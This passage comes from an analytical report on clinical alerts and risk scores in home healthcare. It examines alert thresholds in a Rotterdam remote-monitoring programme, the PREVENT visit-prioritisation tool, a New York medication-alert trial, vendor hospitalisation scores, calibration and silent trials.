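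The signal detection rule, too, recommends discounting alerts that are usually false. But a nurse who learns to discount the least reliable type of alert may start to discount every type. In the 2013 trial, blood pressure caused the most alerts, but only oxygen saturation and heart rate alerts became significantly more frequent in the five days before an admission. A nurse who has closed 30 blood pressure alerts this week could easily close an oxygen alert in the same way.

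For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2025 to study how alert fatigue relates to trust. They classified 26.8% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant to AI alerts. Nurses with high alert fatigue scored 18.9 on intention to override, compared with 9.4 for nurses with low fatigue, on a scale from 8 to 40.

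The group names go beyond what the survey measured. The researchers formed the groups from six measures of strain and support, such as fatigue, sleep and whether nurses felt safe speaking up in their team. They compared the groups' attitudes to AI and named the groups only afterwards. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least strained and had the weakest intention to override alerts. The researchers did not check whether the alerts these nurses would accept were correct. In one scenario, nurses had to say whether they would dismiss a high-risk flag on a stable patient, and dismissing it may well be right.

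The link between fatigue and overriding also results partly from how the survey measures fatigue, because its fatigue questions include dismissing alerts by reflex. The same score covers the number of alerts and their relevance, so the survey can't separate overload from distrust. It recorded what nurses said they would do, at one point in time, in a hospital where only a fifth of them had formal training on the tools. Clej and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the findings hypothesis-generating. The survey supports the idea that tired, unsupported nurses are more willing to dismiss alerts, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how many home care nurses over-trust a score.

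### How the Rotterdam programme filtered its alerts

van Steenkiste and colleagues had something the survey lacked, a year of records showing what nurses did. Between June 2022 and May 2023, 174 patients took 30,184 measurements, which led to 17,293 alerts. The software dealt with 13,647 of these by itself. Most were notices that the patient had missed a measurement, and many of the rest could go out as automatic messages, for instance to say that a patient's target had changed.

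That left 3,646 alerts for the nurses, or 21 per patient. The programme combined each patient's alerts from the same day into one review, for a total of 2,101 reviews. In 1,626 of them (77%), the nurse only did paperwork. The other 475 led to a phone call or a message, and 150 of those changed the patient's treatment.

Just 25 patients accounted for 45% of the reviews, and staff made changes for 13 of them after looking into their cases. Three were the patients given the new thresholds, and three got fresh instructions on measuring. The largest group, seven patients, left the programme and returned to ordinary care because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule. Ending monitoring may have been right for those seven, but an agency that did it routinely would lose track of people who are confused or struggling.

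The paper draws on this experience and seven earlier studies to propose a four-step framework. An agency first makes sure that equipment works and patients know how to use it. Second, it automates routine responses and tests new thresholds on its old data. Third, it reviews the patients who trigger the most alerts, and fourth, it looks for wasted effort in the nurses' workflow. Nobody has yet compared an agency that follows the framework with one that doesn't. The chief executive of Luscii, which makes the monitoring software, co-wrote the paper, as did a researcher at the company.

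### What a higher threshold would miss

Raising the single-reading alert threshold for diastolic pressure (the lower number) from 105 to 110 would have cut those alerts by 47%. The share of alerts needing clinical action would have risen only from 29% to 33%, and the paper concludes that the change looks "relatively safe".

But that share describes only the alerts that remain. The paper doesn't report how many useful alerts disappear, though its percentages imply a number and also reproduce its estimate of the nurses' time saved. The last two columns below are calculated from those percentages.

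| Diastolic threshold | Alerts in the year | Alerts that led to clinical action | Useful alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (current) | 1,023 | 297 | 0 |
| 110 | 542 | about 179 | about 118 |
| 115 | 235 | about 94 | about 203 |
| 120 | 93 | about 46 | about 251 |

The first increase in the threshold removes 481 alerts, or 47%. About 118 of them had led a nurse to call or message the patient, which is 40% of the useful alerts. Removing the same number at random would have lost about 140 useful alerts, so raising the threshold is only slightly better than chance. Raising the systolic threshold from 170 to 180 is no better. It removes 471 of 873 alerts, including about 125 of the 253 useful ones.

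These losses are probably an upper limit on the harm. A patient whose diastolic alert disappears may have another alert the same day, and the programme has separate "complex" alerts for pressure that stays high over several readings. Only about a third of the nurses' clinical actions changed treatment, so the 118 would include roughly 37 treatment changes. The paper also reports no emergency admissions or major heart problems since the programme began, but the programme was using the old thresholds, and the higher ones have only been simulated.

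Raising the threshold from 105 to 110 would save the nurses 2,993 minutes a year, or about 25 minutes for each useful alert lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether they were already keeping up with the alerts. If nurses elsewhere answer 60% of alerts, the rate the paper cites from earlier research on blood pressure monitoring, and miss the rest at random, they would act on about 178 of the 297 useful alerts with the threshold at 105. With the threshold at 110 and time to answer every alert, they would act on 179. An agency whose nurses answer fewer than 60% could therefore catch more useful alerts with the higher threshold. In Rotterdam, where nurses processed every alert sent to them, it would save time but catch fewer useful alerts. Nurses who already pick out the serious alerts, as many seem to, would also gain less from the change than this calculation suggests.

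### Other ways to cut alerts

Personal thresholds seem better than a higher threshold for everyone, given that three patients produced 265 avoidable alerts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also recommend them. But someone has to set and review them, and a limit that suited a patient in March may be too loose by June. If staff raise the limit each time the patient's usual reading rises, a slow decline in health never triggers an alert.

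Trend rules reduce false alerts from one-off readings, but they can delay alerts about real changes. Suppose a man's weight is steady at 80 kg, and the software sends an alert when the average of his last three daily weights differs from that baseline by at least 1.5 kg. If he weighs himself once in a heavy coat that adds 2 kg, the average rises by only 0.7 kg and no alert is sent. If he really gains 2 kg on Monday and keeps it on, the average passes the limit on Wednesday. A rule based on single readings would have sent the alert two days earlier.

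Alerts based on averaged readings can still be mostly false. *Reducing clinically irrelevant alarms* (2018) found that a moving average of blood pressure and heart rate beat fixed thresholds in people with stable heart failure, but the best version produced 293 false alarms and nine true ones. Simple rules about sudden weight change also generate many alerts and still have poor sensitivity, according to Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues (2017) in *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*.

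Severity tiers let a nurse start with the worst cases. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* lists a heart failure programme in which nurses reviewed medium-risk answers and contacted the patient after every high-risk one. Tiers only work if the top one is small. In *Process evaluation and exploration of telehealth in motor neuron disease*, 55% of 585 questionnaire sessions contained at least one red answer and another 42% contained an amber one. Many of the red flags came from swallowing trouble and excess saliva, which are common in the disease, so a red flag was little help in deciding who needed a call that day. Red alerts made up 90% of the home dialysis alerts. A stricter definition of red would help, but staff may then treat amber as safe to ignore.

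Bundling alerts has a smaller downside than the other remedies because it deletes nothing. Rotterdam's nurses had 42% fewer items to open and could see a patient's readings side by side. But it delays review. In a daily bundle, a morning reading waits until somebody opens the list, and the programme combined Saturday's and Sunday's alerts into one review on Monday. That delay is tolerable for most high blood pressure but dangerous for a sudden drop in oxygen.

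An agency can also cap the list at the number of patients its nurses have time to review. At Rotterdam's assumed rates of five minutes for paperwork and ten for a call or message, an average review takes about six minutes, so a nurse can do roughly ten an hour. With two hours a day for monitoring, she would review the 20 most urgent patients. Having a list she can finish might help her attention more than any change to the alerts' colour or wording.

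However, a cap makes the threshold for a call depend on other patients' health. A patient who ranks 18th on a quiet day and gets a call may rank 25th during a flu outbreak and get none, even though his condition is the same. A cap also requires a good ranking, and the Rotterdam figures suggest that how high a single blood pressure reading is gives a poor basis for ranking patients. An agency can exempt certain readings, such as very low oxygen, from the cap, but the list will then be longest on the days when the nurse is busiest.

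## Two decision aids for home care nurses in New York

When a hospital refers patients for home healthcare, the agency has to rank them before it has taken any readings, so staff choose the day of each first visit using only the information in the referral. The Visiting Nurse Service of New York, a large non-profit agency, has tried a tool called PREVENT that helps with this choice. Some years earlier, it ran a randomised trial of an alert about patients with complicated medication. Nurses in that trial ignored the alert more often than they acted on it, which is some evidence against the view that over-trust is the main danger.

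### How PREVENT scores a patient

At the first visit, a nurse reviews the patient's medicines, looks at the home and finds out who is there to help. Medicare requires this visit within 48 hours of referral. Zolnoori, McDonald and colleagues argue in *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-Homecare Transition* (2021) that 48 hours may be too late for many patients. About one home care patient in five returns to hospital within 60 days, and as many as 68% of those returns happen in the first two weeks.

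PREVENT, short for Priority for the First Nursing Visit Tool, sorts new patients into "high" and "medium or low" priority. It uses five factors: wounds, depression, needing help or equipment to use the toilet, the number of medicines and the number of other conditions. A wound adds 15 points, and each further condition adds one. A total above 26 makes the patient high priority.

The points are based on the weights in a logistic regression, a model that estimates the odds of an outcome from several factors at once. *Developing a Tool to Support Decisions on Patient Prioritization* (Topaz, 2015) gives the odds ratio for each factor, and each weight is the logarithm of that ratio. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the odds ratios, on the scale that gives a wound 15 points.

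| Factor | Odds ratio for high priority | Points | Sample patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound | 1.88 | 15 | 15 |
| Needs help or equipment for toileting | 2.02 | about 17 | 0 |
| Depression | 1.73 | about 13 | 0 |
| Each medicine | 1.04 | about 1 | 8 |
| Each further condition | 1.04 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 27 |

The sample patient is an invented 79-year-old woman, home after an operation with a surgical wound, eight medicines and four other conditions. Her score makes her high priority by one point. If the hospital's list left out one of her medicines, she would score 26 and be placed in the lower group.

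A man with heart failure, 14 medicines and six conditions would score about 20, well short of the cut-off, if he had no wound, no recorded depression and no trouble using the toilet. Living alone would not change his score. Topaz looked at living arrangements, caregiver availability and recent hospital stays, but none of these is among the final model's five factors.

### Learning from nurses

Topaz built PREVENT from the decisions of 20 nurses with expertise in care transitions, who judged how urgently 519 older adults referred to home healthcare needed a first visit. The model therefore estimates whether an experienced nurse would want to see a patient early. Its training data did not include what happened to patients afterwards, so a "high priority" rating does not mean that the patient is likely to go to hospital.

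A nurse may have good reason to see a patient with a surgical wound on the first day, because the dressing needs changing. But in one model of actual readmissions among home healthcare patients, those with surgical wounds went back to hospital less often than others. A care manager who read the PREVENT label as a forecast of readmission would overestimate the risk for some of these patients and might underestimate it for the man with heart failure.

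Training a model on nurses' judgements has some advantages over training it on outcomes, which depend partly on the care patients received. If nurses always hurry to the frailest patients and keep them out of hospital, a model trained on admissions may learn that such patients are safe to leave. Training on expert judgement avoids that problem and the distortions that come from training a score on the cost of care.

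However, the tool reproduces the nurses' mistakes as well as their expertise. Zolnoori and colleagues report that nurses' decisions about priority vary significantly, and that they have limited and often inaccurate information about incoming patients. If most of the 20 nurses underrated the same kind of patient, PREVENT will probably do so too. A nurse whose own opinion matches the label may then feel reassured, even though both could result from the same oversight.

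### What the cut-off misses

Topaz reports an AUC of 0.76 and, at the chosen cut-off, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 57.9%. The predicted outcome is a nurse's decision, so these figures measure agreement with nurses.

Suppose 100 patients are referred and expert nurses would give 40 of them priority. PREVENT would flag 32 of those 40 as high priority, along with about 25 of the other 60, for a total of about 57. If the agency has nurses for only 30 early visits, someone still has to choose among the flagged patients, and staff can't use the label to rank them because they see only the category.

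The tool will flag a large share of patients wherever it is used. With a specificity of 57.9%, it would flag 42% of patients even if the nurses thought none of them urgent. The protocol for the larger study appears to expect 1,508 high-priority patients out of 2,094, or 72%. Topaz acknowledges that the tool needs better specificity and that it needs work before wider use.

The eight missed patients matter more than the 25 extra ones. An unnecessary early visit takes up a slot and may delay somebody else, but the patient at least sees a nurse. A patient wrongly placed in the lower group may wait until the end of the 48 hours, or longer if the agency is short of staff. If she has come home with a new blood thinner and keeps taking the old one, a nurse would probably notice at the first visit, and a day's delay could mean a serious bleed.

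The patient would also be in a group with a reassuring name, "medium or low priority." Before the tool existed, a worried intake nurse might have pushed for a visit the next morning. That label on the referral gives the nurse less reason to argue for an early visit and the scheduler less reason to listen to her.

### A pilot with 176 patients

*Improving patient prioritization during hospital-homecare transition* (Topaz, Trifilio and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of PREVENT on patients referred in April and May 2016. For the first 90 patients, the researchers calculated the score but did not share it. For the next 86, they gave it to the intake nurses who influence scheduling. High-priority patients in the second group had their first visit after 1.8 days on average, compared with 2.2 days in the first group. Rehospitalisation among all patients fell from 21.1% to 11.7%.

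These results are encouraging, but the percentages correspond to only about 19 patients in the first phase and ten in the second. A simple comparison of those counts gives a P value of about .09. Zolnoori and colleagues report .03 from a log-rank test, which also accounts for how soon patients went back to hospital. The difference in visit times had a P value of .09, so the evidence that the tool led to earlier visits is fairly weak.

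The size of the fall is also hard to explain. The average gain was 0.4 days, or about ten hours, which seems unlikely to have prevented almost half of all rehospitalisations, especially since the tool was not meant to speed up visits to patients in the lower group. The label may also have made nurses more attentive in later visits. But the patients in the two phases could have differed, and Zolnoori and colleagues concede that their pilot was small and that they may not have adjusted enough for such differences.

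An agency with fewer spare nurses might not gain even the ten hours, because it may have nobody to send to a patient labeled high-priority. Staff interviewed for *Context and determinants for implementing a sepsis survivor care transition intervention* described severe shortages, and one doubted that home care could manage a visit within 48 hours.

### The larger study

A study of 1,915 patients from two New York hospitals ran from August 2023 to spring 2024. Zolnoori and colleagues had planned it as another before-and-after comparison, in which scores would be hidden for about three months and then shared for about three months. They decided against randomising because the admission staff work closely together, so what they learned from the tool about some patients would affect how they handled the rest. Instead they planned to match similar high-risk patients from the two periods.

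If the 1,915 patients were split roughly evenly between the periods, the study could reliably detect a fall in rehospitalisation from 20% to 15%, about half the fall in the pilot. It should therefore show whether the pilot result was roughly right.

The study's results appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov in October 2025, but accounts elsewhere omit the figures. A May 2026 copy of the record, *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-homecare Transition*, lists the results as available but includes none. The only papers listed with the study are the pilot and the protocol, which don't show whether PREVENT keeps patients out of hospital. An agency considering it should first get the figures from the official record.

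Even those figures may not be enough to judge the tool's effect. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-homecare Transition (PREVENT)*, another copy of the record, puts all 1,915 patients in a single group that received the tool. Without the rate from the earlier period, that group's rehospitalisation rate would not show whether the tool had any effect. An older version of the record, MedPath's *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-homecare Transition*, lists rehospitalisation and a usability rating by staff as the outcomes. It leaves out the time to the first visit, which the tool is supposed to change and which was a planned outcome in the protocol.

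### An alert about complicated medication

The agency's earlier trial had a much stronger design. *Improving Medication Management Practices and Care Transitions through Technology* (Feldman, Pezzin and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that ran from 2008 to 2012 with 500 nurses and 7,919 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 165 nurses to receive the alert and 335 to carry on as usual. All of a nurse's eligible patients went into the nurse's group.

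The software scored each new patient's medication on the Medication Regimen Complexity Index. The score rises with the number of drugs, and a drug adds more if the patient has to inhale or inject it, take it several times a day or follow special instructions such as cutting a tablet in half. The researchers set the threshold at 24.5 because the fifth of patients with the highest scores had gone to hospital and to emergency departments significantly more often. Patients in the trial took about 13 medicines on average.

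When a patient scored above the threshold, a nurse in the alert group received an email on her tablet during the first week of care and another four days later. The email named the patient, explained what can make a regimen complex and listed any high-risk drugs, such as blood thinners. It also directed her to a new module in the patient's record that suggested what to assess, what to teach and when to contact the doctor. A workbook for the patient came separately by internal post.

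None of this had a measurable effect on patients overall. In both groups, just over 6% of patients dropped below the complexity threshold, almost 17% visited an emergency department and about a fifth were hospitalized. Interviews with 826 patients also found no difference between the groups in what the nurses had done. In each group, 42% said their nurse had given them educational materials, even though only one group of nurses had received the workbooks.

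### Who used it

Of the 165 nurses with the alert, 136 (82%) used the module at least once, but they recorded using it for only 42% of their 2,550 patients. Similarly, *Reducing Potentially Inappropriate Prescriptions for Older Patients Using Computerized Decision Support Tools* reports that health professionals followed between 33% and 55% of recommendations in trials of decision aids for prescribing to older people. The comparison is rough because the New York figure is a share of patients and the others are shares of recommendations.

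When nurses did use the module, they mostly recorded simple advice, such as keeping the medicine list up to date. They advised about 10% of patients to talk to a doctor about simplifying the regimen, and contacted the doctor themselves for fewer than 2%. Simplifying the regimen was the most direct way to deal with the problem that had triggered the alert, but Feldman and colleagues suggest that many nurses lacked the knowledge or confidence to propose it.

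The 29 nurses who never used the module were younger than those who did (41 versus 45 on average) and had fewer patients in the trial. Fewer patients meant fewer chances to try the module, so that difference may not reflect the nurses' attitudes at all. The nurses who never used it also tended to have worked at the agency for less time, and more of them were paid per visit (55% versus 37%), though chance could explain either of those differences. A nurse paid per visit earns nothing extra for spending ten more minutes on a medication review.

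Use also varied with the patient. Nurses were more likely to open the module for people with heart disease or a history of stroke, and less likely when someone else had taken over the case, because the email had gone to the original nurse. They also used it less for patients covered only by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and for Black patients, for whom the odds of use were 0.65 times those for similar white patients. If nurses used the module for 45% of white patients, that would mean they used it for about 35% of similar Black patients.

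Feldman and colleagues call this their most disconcerting finding and could not fully explain it. They wonder whether nurses had to spend more time on other problems affecting these patients' health. Whatever the cause, an effective decision aid could widen differences in care if its use is optional for staff.

The agency gave nurses no training session on why complex regimens are risky, and using the module was optional. Nurses already had other modules to complete and automatic warnings about drug interactions to read. Such warnings can wear nurses down when too many are trivial, and *Computerized medication alert systems may need to be more specific* suggests this is often the case in home healthcare. About 23% of patients left the service within two weeks. A nurse with two or three visits left and a worsening pressure ulcer to treat could reasonably decide to put off dealing with the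 medicine list.

### Would more use have helped?

The best argument that under-use harmed patients comes from a comparison within the alert group. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, 17.9% of patients whose nurse used the module went to hospital, compared with 21.3% of the rest. If the module caused that whole difference, using it for the other 1,474 patients would have prevented about 50 hospital stays. Feldman and colleagues say patients benefited when nurses used the module.

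The trial's overall result doesn't rule this out. A reduction of 3.4 percentage points in 42% of patients comes to 1.4 points across the whole group, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The rates in the two randomised groups were about 20% and 21%.

But nurses chose when to use the module, and timing alone could produce the same pattern, as it could with the interventions after Presage's alerts. A patient who returned to the hospital on the third day would usually count as a case without the module.

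In the alert group, medication complexity dropped below the threshold for 8.1% of patients whose nurse used the module and 4.5% of the others. If the module had caused this difference, the rate in the usual-care group, which had no module, should have been close to 4.5%. It was just over 6%, almost exactly the average for the whole alert group. The nurses therefore seem to have used the module mostly with patients whose regimens were going to become simpler anyway. A similar pattern of use may explain the difference in hospital stays, though those figures fit a real benefit better than the medication figures do.

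### Over-trust or under-use

In the medication trial, nurses had the email, the module and the workbook, but for most patients they recorded no action in the module. This is good evidence that nurses don't always follow software recommendations. An agency in this position gains nothing from warning its nurses about automation bias. It would do better to train them, give them time to act on the alert, and check that the recommended action works.

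The trial included only patients who had scored above the threshold, so the researchers could see when nurses didn't act on an alert, but not when nurses were less careful because there was no alert. For example, a patient with a score of 23 and a dangerous combination of drugs was not in the study. An unused alert also isn't always a case of under-reliance, because the nurse with the pressure ulcer to treat may have been right.

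The two tools also differ in the work they create. Acting on the medication alert meant extra reading, teaching and perhaps a difficult call to a doctor. Accepting PREVENT's "medium or low" label means less work, because the scheduler can book an ordinary visit. If automation bias comes from a preference for the least mental effort, as Drnec and colleagues hold, staff will tend to accept advice that reduces their work and neglect advice that adds to it. This is an inference from two tools at one agency, but it would explain why the same nurses might under-use an alert and over-trust a low score.

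The way PREVENT reaches staff adds to the second risk. In the plan for the larger study, administrative intake coordinators were to copy the recommendation into the agency's record, clinical managers would then phone the patient, and schedulers would set the date. Only the managers were likely to learn something that contradicted the recommendation, and they would have had to think it worth raising.

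Zolnoori and colleagues planned to examine about 100 cases in which staff had departed from the recommendation, looking for factors that PREVENT had missed. It is sensible to treat overrides as possible evidence about the tool, but this review would miss patients whom the tool had wrongly placed in the lower-priority group and staff had left there. To find them, an agency could have an experienced nurse assess a random sample of lower-priority referrals on the day they arrive, without seeing the tool's label.

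## Hospitalisation risk scores in American home health software

Topaz published PREVENT's five factors, so an agency can work out why a patient scored 27 and what would have changed the result. Companies that sell patient record systems to American home health agencies publish much less about the risk scores built into their software. To know how far to trust one of these scores, an agency usually has to test it on its own patients.

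### What the vendors publish

Homecare Homebase has a tool that labels each patient as at low, medium or high risk of hospitalisation in the next 14 days. According to *Predict*, the company's summary for customers, the tool uses live data from the patient's record, displays the risk level with contributing factors and leaves the decision to the clinician. The summary gives no performance figures and no percentages for the three labels. A nurse deciding whether to bring a visit forward would want to know whether "high" means a 10% or a 40% risk.

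MatrixCare's record system can display scores from Mosai Pulse, formerly Medalogix Pulse. MatrixCare's *Reducing hospitalizations with Mosai Pulse* reports that agencies using Pulse have seen an 8.2% reduction in unwanted hospital transfers, but it cites no study, comparison group or time period. If 20 in every 100 patients would otherwise have gone to hospital, a relative reduction of 8.2% would lower that to about 18. A change in the mix of referrals could easily cause a drop of that size. The article also gives a hypothetical example of a nurse who sees a flag, visits that afternoon and keeps the patient out of hospital with a small change in medication.

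*Predicting Hospitalization Risk in Home Health Using Axxess intelligence™*, by Carlson, Philips and colleagues, describes a model that Axxess built from nearly 800,000 patient records from 2024. The model uses 84 risk factors and was trained on 60% of the data and tested on the other 40%. It was 85% accurate for readmissions and 83% accurate for hospitalisations. Of the patients labelled "At Most Risk", 63% went to hospital, compared with 15% of everyone else. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 40% and 11%.

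The white paper doesn't give the size of the "At Most Risk" group, but the other figures allow an estimate. Suppose the accuracy figures treat membership of the group as a prediction of hospitalisation. Both of them then imply that the group contains 8% or 9% of patients. For 1,000 patients, the hospitalisation figures would look roughly like this:

| | Went to hospital | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
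| At Most Risk | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 137 | 773 | 910 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

A 63% positive predictive value is high, and it would make sense for a care manager to call those 90 patients first. But about 70% of the patients who went to hospital would be outside the group. This is hard to see from the accuracy figure, as it was with Cera's tool, because predicting that nobody would go to hospital would be right for 81% of patients. Predicting no readmissions would be right about 86% of the time, slightly more often than the model. Axxess may have used a different threshold for its accuracy figures, which would change these estimates.

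Carlson and colleagues also report that most hospitalisations occurred among patients with the top 40% of scores. Random scores would place 40% of hospitalisations in that group, so "most" could mean a small improvement or a large one. They don't explain whether they kept all of a patient's records together when they split the data into training and test sets. If some patients had records in both sets, they partly tested the model on people it had already learned from. The white paper has no AUC, no calibration figures and no test on patients from outside the company's data.

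Axxess also applies the 85% figure more broadly than the white paper's results, which give it only for readmissions. The white paper's introduction applies "up to 85% accuracy" to spotting at-risk patients in general, and Axxess' *Predicting Hospitalization Risk in Home-Based Care* (2026) applies it to identifying patients likely to need acute care.

### What researchers have published

*Building a Time-Series Model to Predict Hospitalization Risks in Home Health Care* (2024) addresses three weaknesses of earlier home health models, which made little use of clinical notes, lumped data together over time and may have been biased against some demographic groups. A time-series model takes account of the order of events, so two bad days can count differently depending on whether they come before or after three good weeks. The project's aims included comparing prediction windows of different lengths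 and checking performance across demographic groups.

Other American studies suggest that notes and timing are worth including. Evans (2023), in *Clinical notes and care coordination calls as important predictors*, analysed nearly 200 initial variables across 86,866 episodes of home care. The strongest predictor of a hospital or emergency visit was the proportion of notes that recorded something concerning, followed by frequent calls to the patient's family. Chae, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a clinical decision support framework for integrating predictive models*, studied 9,362 home health patients with heart failure and found that information from the last few visits was particularly important. They propose an alert for newly rising risk, but have not tested it in practice. A score that relies on a five-week-old OASIS assessment would lack this recent information.

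Using clinical notes may do less to make a model fair. In *Comparing the influence of social risk factors on machine learning model performance*, Hobensack, Davoudi and colleagues added social factors from clinical notes to models for one American agency and compared the results by race and ethnicity. The social factors had only a modest effect.

Morris, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting risk of hospitalization among adult home care clients*, took a simpler approach by building a nine-category scale, HospRisk-HC, from interRAI Home Care assessments in Belgium, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. Among people with no hospital stay in the 90 days before the first assessment, between 8.9% and 33.5% had one in the 90 days before follow-up, depending on their category. Among those with a stay in that earlier period, the range was 50.9% to 71.5%.

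The scale needs no free text or machine learning, and its large sample makes the average rates precise. But the prediction model used 1.8 million follow-up assessments, compared with 2.9 million at baseline, so many people who died or left home care early are probably missing. The scale also relies heavily on previous hospital stays. An American agency whose patients mostly come straight from hospital would put most of them in the top categories, with stated risks above 50%, although only about one home care patient in five returns to hospital within 60 days. The scale's longer 90-day window is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The agency would also need to complete interRAI assessments in addition to the OASIS assessments that Medicare requires.

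The 2022 systematic review *Prediction models for the prediction of unplanned hospital admissions*, by Klunder, Panneman and colleagues, found 19 studies of models for people aged 65 and over living at home. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, and the risk of bias was high, mainly because of how the researchers had analysed their data. Only two studies developed models in people receiving home or community care. The review excluded readmission models, and its shortest prediction period was 4.5 months, so its AUCs are a rough guide to how well a 14-day score should perform.

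A common problem in the analysis is too few events for the number of candidate predictors. The review's rule of thumb is more than 20 events per candidate predictor, and often more than 200 for machine learning. Udsen, Stausholm and colleagues (2022), in *A novel approach for predicting acute hospitalizations among elderly recipients*, trained their Danish home care models on 242 periods that ended in hospital and considered 857 candidate predictors, about 0.3 events per predictor. Their machine learning model had an AUC of 0.99 on patients held back from training. With so few events, that result needs testing in another municipality before anyone relies on it.

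In the same study, a simpler model, a logistic regression, had a respectable AUC of 0.73, but its alerts would have been almost useless. Only 0.4% of the two-week periods in the data led to an acute hospitalisation, and the area under the model's precision-recall curve was 0.01. That area is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, so about 1 alert in 100 would have been right. Udsen and colleagues call the model unusable in practice.

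A score can also rank patients less accurately when it is used in a new place. Klunder, Bordonis and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting unplanned hospital visits in older home care recipients*, tested seven existing scores on 2,446 people in six European countries. DIVERT, a scale from Canadian home care, had an AUC for hospital admissions of 0.73 in Iceland but 0.57 in Italy. A plain count of emergency visits and unplanned admissions in the previous 90 days did better than DIVERT in Italy (0.61) and almost as well in Belgium (0.67 against 0.68). A vendor's score should at least predict admissions better than this free count.

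The share of people admitted to hospital ranged from 11.5% in Germany to 44% in Italy. Because these rates differ so much, a single set of percentages is unlikely to suit every country. Klunder and colleagues rated the scores' calibration moderate to poor.

### Calibration: when a 20% risk means 11%

The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks patients. If a vendor halved every prediction, so that 40% became 20% and 10% became 5%, the AUC would stay the same, but at least one set of percentages would be wrong. Wrong percentages matter little to a care manager who calls the top ten names on a list, but they matter a lot if her agency visits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

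To draw a calibration plot, an analyst sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into groups, often ten of equal size. Each group becomes a point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of its patients who went to hospital on the vertical axis. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the tool overstates risk, and points above it mean the tool understates risk.

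Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting this equation to the agency's own data, where log-odds means the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 to check whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A negative intercept means they are too high.

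The slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.6, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has an actual risk of about 70%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% has an actual risk of about 15%. Such extreme predictions are typical of an overfitted model. For someone reading a dashboard, the underestimate is more dangerous, because a 5% risk looks like a good reason not to call the patient.

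Suppose a vendor builds a well-calibrated tool at agencies where 8% of patients go to hospital within the prediction period, and sells it to an agency where 4% do. The odds are 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, at the original agencies and 0.04/0.96, or 0.042, at the new one. If only the base rate differs, each patient's predicted odds need to be multiplied by 0.042/0.087, or about 0.48. A predicted risk of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, then becomes odds of 0.12, or a risk of about 11%.

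| Risk on the dashboard | Actual risk at the new agency |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 24% |

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The slope in the equation is still 1, and the intercept is the logarithm of 0.48, or about −0.74.

"Only the base rate differs" is a strong assumption. It means that patients who go to hospital have the same mix of characteristics at both agencies, and so do patients who stay at home. If the new agency's rate is lower because its patients are younger and have fewer illnesses, a tool that includes age and illness may already give them lower scores. Multiplying by 0.48 would then correct for the difference twice. The agency can check by averaging the tool's uncorrected predictions for its patients. If the average is near 4%, the tool needs no correction for the base rate.

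Some training methods also distort the percentages. Udsen and colleagues tried adding artificial hospitalisations to their training data until the two outcomes were equally common. This can help a model learn about rare events, but it trains the model as if hospitalisation happened half the time. By the same calculation, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of about 0.4%. The researchers did not recalibrate their models, so the outputs should not be read as probabilities.

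### The Epic Sepsis Model

In one prominent hospital case, a score built into record software did much worse in an outside test. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, included a score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

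Epic's sepsis model was poorly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. The new version also relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alert that depends on that order.

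Home health scores, like Cera's, may have the same flaw. In Evans's study, frequent calls to the family predicted hospitalisation, probably because nurses ring families when they are worried about a patient.

### Testing a score while staff can't see it

An agency can start by testing a risk score on old data. In *Prediction of unplanned hospital admissions using the interRAI DIVERT scale* (2026), Al Aranji, Astell and colleagues used one year of home care assessments from urban New Zealand and checked hospital records for unplanned admissions within 90 days. This method is quick and puts no patient at risk. But old records can include notes that a nurse entered after the patient had left for hospital, which wouldn't have been available when a live score was calculated.

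A silent trial avoids that problem. The software scores current patients as it would in normal use. The agency stores each score with its date and time but hides it from everyone who makes decisions about care, so staff work as before. At the end of the prediction period, an analyst compares the scores with what happened.

Suppose the agency has 500 patients, scores each one every 14 days and sees 4% go to hospital in each period, or 20 hospitalisations a fortnight. Statisticians often recommend testing a model on at least 100 events, in this case hospitalisations, and preferably 200, so the trial would last between 10 and 20 weeks. With 80 patients, it would take more than a year to reach 100. A small agency would do better to pool its data with similar agencies or ask the vendor for those agencies' results.

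The agency also needs a reliable way to learn about admissions. If families forget to report a third of them, a well-calibrated tool will appear to overstate risk. Hospital or claims records can identify the missing admissions. The agency also needs to count deaths at home separately, since a patient who died without going to hospital would otherwise look like a success.

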